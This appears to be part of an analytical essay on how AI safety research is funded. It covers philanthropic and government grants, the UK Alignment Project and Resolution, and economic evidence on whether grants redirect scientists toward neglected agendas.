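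Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, before papers on AI control became common. Control wasn't yet a separate agenda in 2021, so the funder must have chosen the team, which then developed the agenda. Work on RLHF grew rapidly without itemised grants, because companies had their own reasons to pay for it. Grants probably matter most to agendas that nobody else will pay for.

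### Government money

Government bodies account for about $339 million of the $764 million in grants itemised in the genealogy, nearly all of it since 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute has the largest share, at $159 million, followed by ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, with $74 million, and Canada's safety institute, with $36.5 million. The compiler concludes that governments overtook philanthropists around 2023.

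That conclusion looks out of date. The genealogy lacks Coefficient Giving's totals for 2025 and 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed more than all the government money the genealogy lists. Some of the government figures are also announced budgets rather than money paid out.

Much of the government money went to evals, an agenda that already had many people working on it. Canada, Australia and the European Union provided about $66 million of the $97 million for evals. This is unsurprising, since governments need tests to decide whether a model is dangerous.

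ARIA put £59 million into one unusual agenda, Safeguarded AI. That was more than twice the budget of the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's fund for outside research. Safeguarded AI researchers try to write a mathematical model of the setting in which an AI will act and a specification of what counts as safe there. Software then checks the AI's proposed actions against both. If the mathematical models turn out to be too crude for real settings, most of the programme could fail at once.

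### Calls for a wider range of research

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants needed only a 300-word expression of interest to start, even if they had barely thought about the topics. Open Philanthropy also asked interpretability researchers to look beyond sparse autoencoders.

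Open Philanthropy's call for proposals marked eight areas as favourites, including control evals, experiments on models that pretend to be aligned, and practical uses of interpretability. It set a high bar for proposals on model designs that are easier to understand, conceptual work on AI risk, and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy thought it possible that no existing approach would be enough for superintelligence, yet it advised applicants who could choose between topics to avoid the moonshots. It acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". The call therefore encouraged variety mainly within experimental work on language models. Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published an assessment of what the call achieved.

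The Alignment Project went further towards theory. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it deliberately chose areas that it thinks the safety community underrates. The eleven areas range from cryptography to cognitive science, and include interpretability, AI control and benchmarks. According to AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the team wrote the agenda as questions for particular disciplines so that specialists could go straight to the questions in their own field. A cryptographer could apply without first learning the alignment literature.

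More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. As UK AISI describes the process, staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60 projects in eight countries to share £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money but says it had no influence on the selection.

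Some awards brought in people from well outside the field. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will study how rules, incentives and control over what an AI remembers could shape its behaviour. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will test a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. Other awards went to more familiar topics. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen received money for five researchers to spend two years studying whether models can tell when they are being tested.

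The institute announced the awards only in February 2026, so it is too early to judge the research. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised a second round for that summer. UK AISI now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants. A researcher who switched topics for a two-year project can't count on the same fund to renew it.

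### A large employer for theory

Some members of the team that ran the Alignment Project have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment theory and related experiments. Of the six other founders, two come from the institute's alignment team and four from Timaeus, a group that uses singular learning theory to study how training shapes neural networks. The institute hasn't linked its researchers' departure to the missing second round.

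Resolution's founders believe that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets". They want 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years, spread across areas such as debate, learning theory and game theory. A few research directors will choose what to work on and hire their own teams. The founders expect ideas from one area to fill gaps in another, which happens slowly when researchers work in separate organisations.

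Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, its largest AI safety grant and more than four times the value of all 60 Alignment Project awards. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at first. The grant process took six weeks. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, to start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. That decision came 12 days after the first conversation.

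These grants show that a dominant funder can quickly change the position of a small agenda. It is less certain whether they add theorists to the field. Resolution concedes that it may compete with other new organisations for the same experienced researchers, and it doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. Hiring mathematicians from outside alignment would add to the number of theorists, but if most of its staff come from existing theory groups, it will mostly bring current theorists together.

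Coefficient Giving is also looking for people who could start new organisations. Through *Project Tailwind*, it offers a bounty for referring successful founders and sends out talent scouts. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up together, has a narrower aim. It is reserving its remaining money for tightly defined projects on urgent bottlenecks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

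A company or a conference can also widen the range of alignment research without a large grant programme. AE Studio uses income from its software consultancy to work on what it calls neglected approaches. In one project, its researchers train a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, on the theory that deception depends on representing them differently. They can try this without persuading a grant committee, but they still have to choose which unusual ideas to pursue.

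The ILIAD conference gives theorists an audience that can understand their results. In the credit example, 12 of 100 researchers moved to the less popular approach when the chance that people would recognise a success there rose from 0.5 to 0.75, with no change in funding. A specialist conference might have a similar effect if employers and funders trust the people who attend. Otherwise theorists will gain recognition mainly from one another, which won't get them jobs or grants.

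### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The best evidence on whether grants redirect scientists comes from medicine. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) studies competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the agency wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

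Myers also estimated how much it costs to get scientists to change topics. He used the money available in each competition, how closely each scientist's earlier work matched its topic, and whether that scientist applied. Someone who applies despite a poor match presumably thinks the possible grant is worth the trouble of changing. He estimated that scientists would need to expect about $4 million before changing their work by 30%, which is a common amount of change in the data. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a change of one standard deviation, which Myers considered small, would require an extra $1 million a year, or four times the usual funds.

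These are expected amounts, so a scientist with a one-in-five chance of winning would need a $20 million grant to expect $4 million. The Alignment Project offered far less, about £34,000 per application from its £27 million, yet it received more than 800 applications. A short first application takes little effort, and some applicants already worked on AI safety. Letting economists apply as economists may also have reduced how much they had to change their research. If so, bringing the problem closer to outsiders' existing work is a cheaper way to attract them than offering more money.

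The $4 million figure probably doesn't apply to alignment. Biomedical scientists train for many years in one specialism, and many run laboratories built around it. An interpretability researcher could move to AI control in a few months, although moving to agent foundations would take much longer. Newcomers have even less to give up, so funding a theory fellowship is probably a cheaper way to get another theorist than persuading an established experimenter to switch. The effect might also last long enough, since some researchers think four or five years is most of the time left.

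Paying more to redirect scientists can still be worthwhile. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found signs that targeted competitions attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. He also knew of no grant from a major science agency whose purpose was simply to let scientists change their focus. Open Philanthropy offered something close to this in alignment, with career grants for people who wanted to move into the field. Researchers who want to change agendas within alignment usually have to propose a project on the new agenda before they have had time to learn it.

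### Work neglected for good reason

All these funders still have to distinguish promising neglected work from work that people neglect because it is unlikely to succeed. This is harder than judging popular work, even for equally good reviewers. Suppose 5 of 100 proposals on neglected agendas are promising, and reviewers approve 80% of the promising ones and 20% of the rest. They approve 4 promising proposals and 19 others, so only 17% of the grants go to promising work. If 30 of 100 proposals on popular agendas are promising, the same reviewers approve 24 of them and 14 others, so 63% of the grants go to promising work.

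Grants for neglected agendas could still be the better use of money. At the Alignment Project's average of £450,000, the 23 grants would cost about £10 million, or £2.6 million for each promising project. That would be cheap if one of those projects led to a method that worked when the popular ones failed. But a funder who measures success by the share of grants that produce good papers will count most of these grants as failures and may stop making them.

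Better reviewers would help, but they are hard to find. An economist can tell whether a theorem about incentives is correct and interesting, but not necessarily whether it would help to align an AI system. A safety researcher may be able to judge its use for alignment but not the theorem itself. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on scaling up its impact, and it has shortened its investigations to make decisions faster. This favours people with established reputations, such as Irving and Tsimerman, because a grantmaker would need more time to assess an unknown researcher with an equally good idea.

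Funders would lose less money on bad projects if they made smaller first grants. A funder could give each of the 23 projects £50,000, for a total of £1.15 million, and continue with the best ones. This works only if a few months are enough to tell good projects from bad ones, and for slow theoretical work they often aren't. Resolution avoids that problem because the later part of its grant depends on hiring and computing needs rather than on early results. But this means Coefficient Giving could pay the full $160 million before anyone knows whether the theories are useful.
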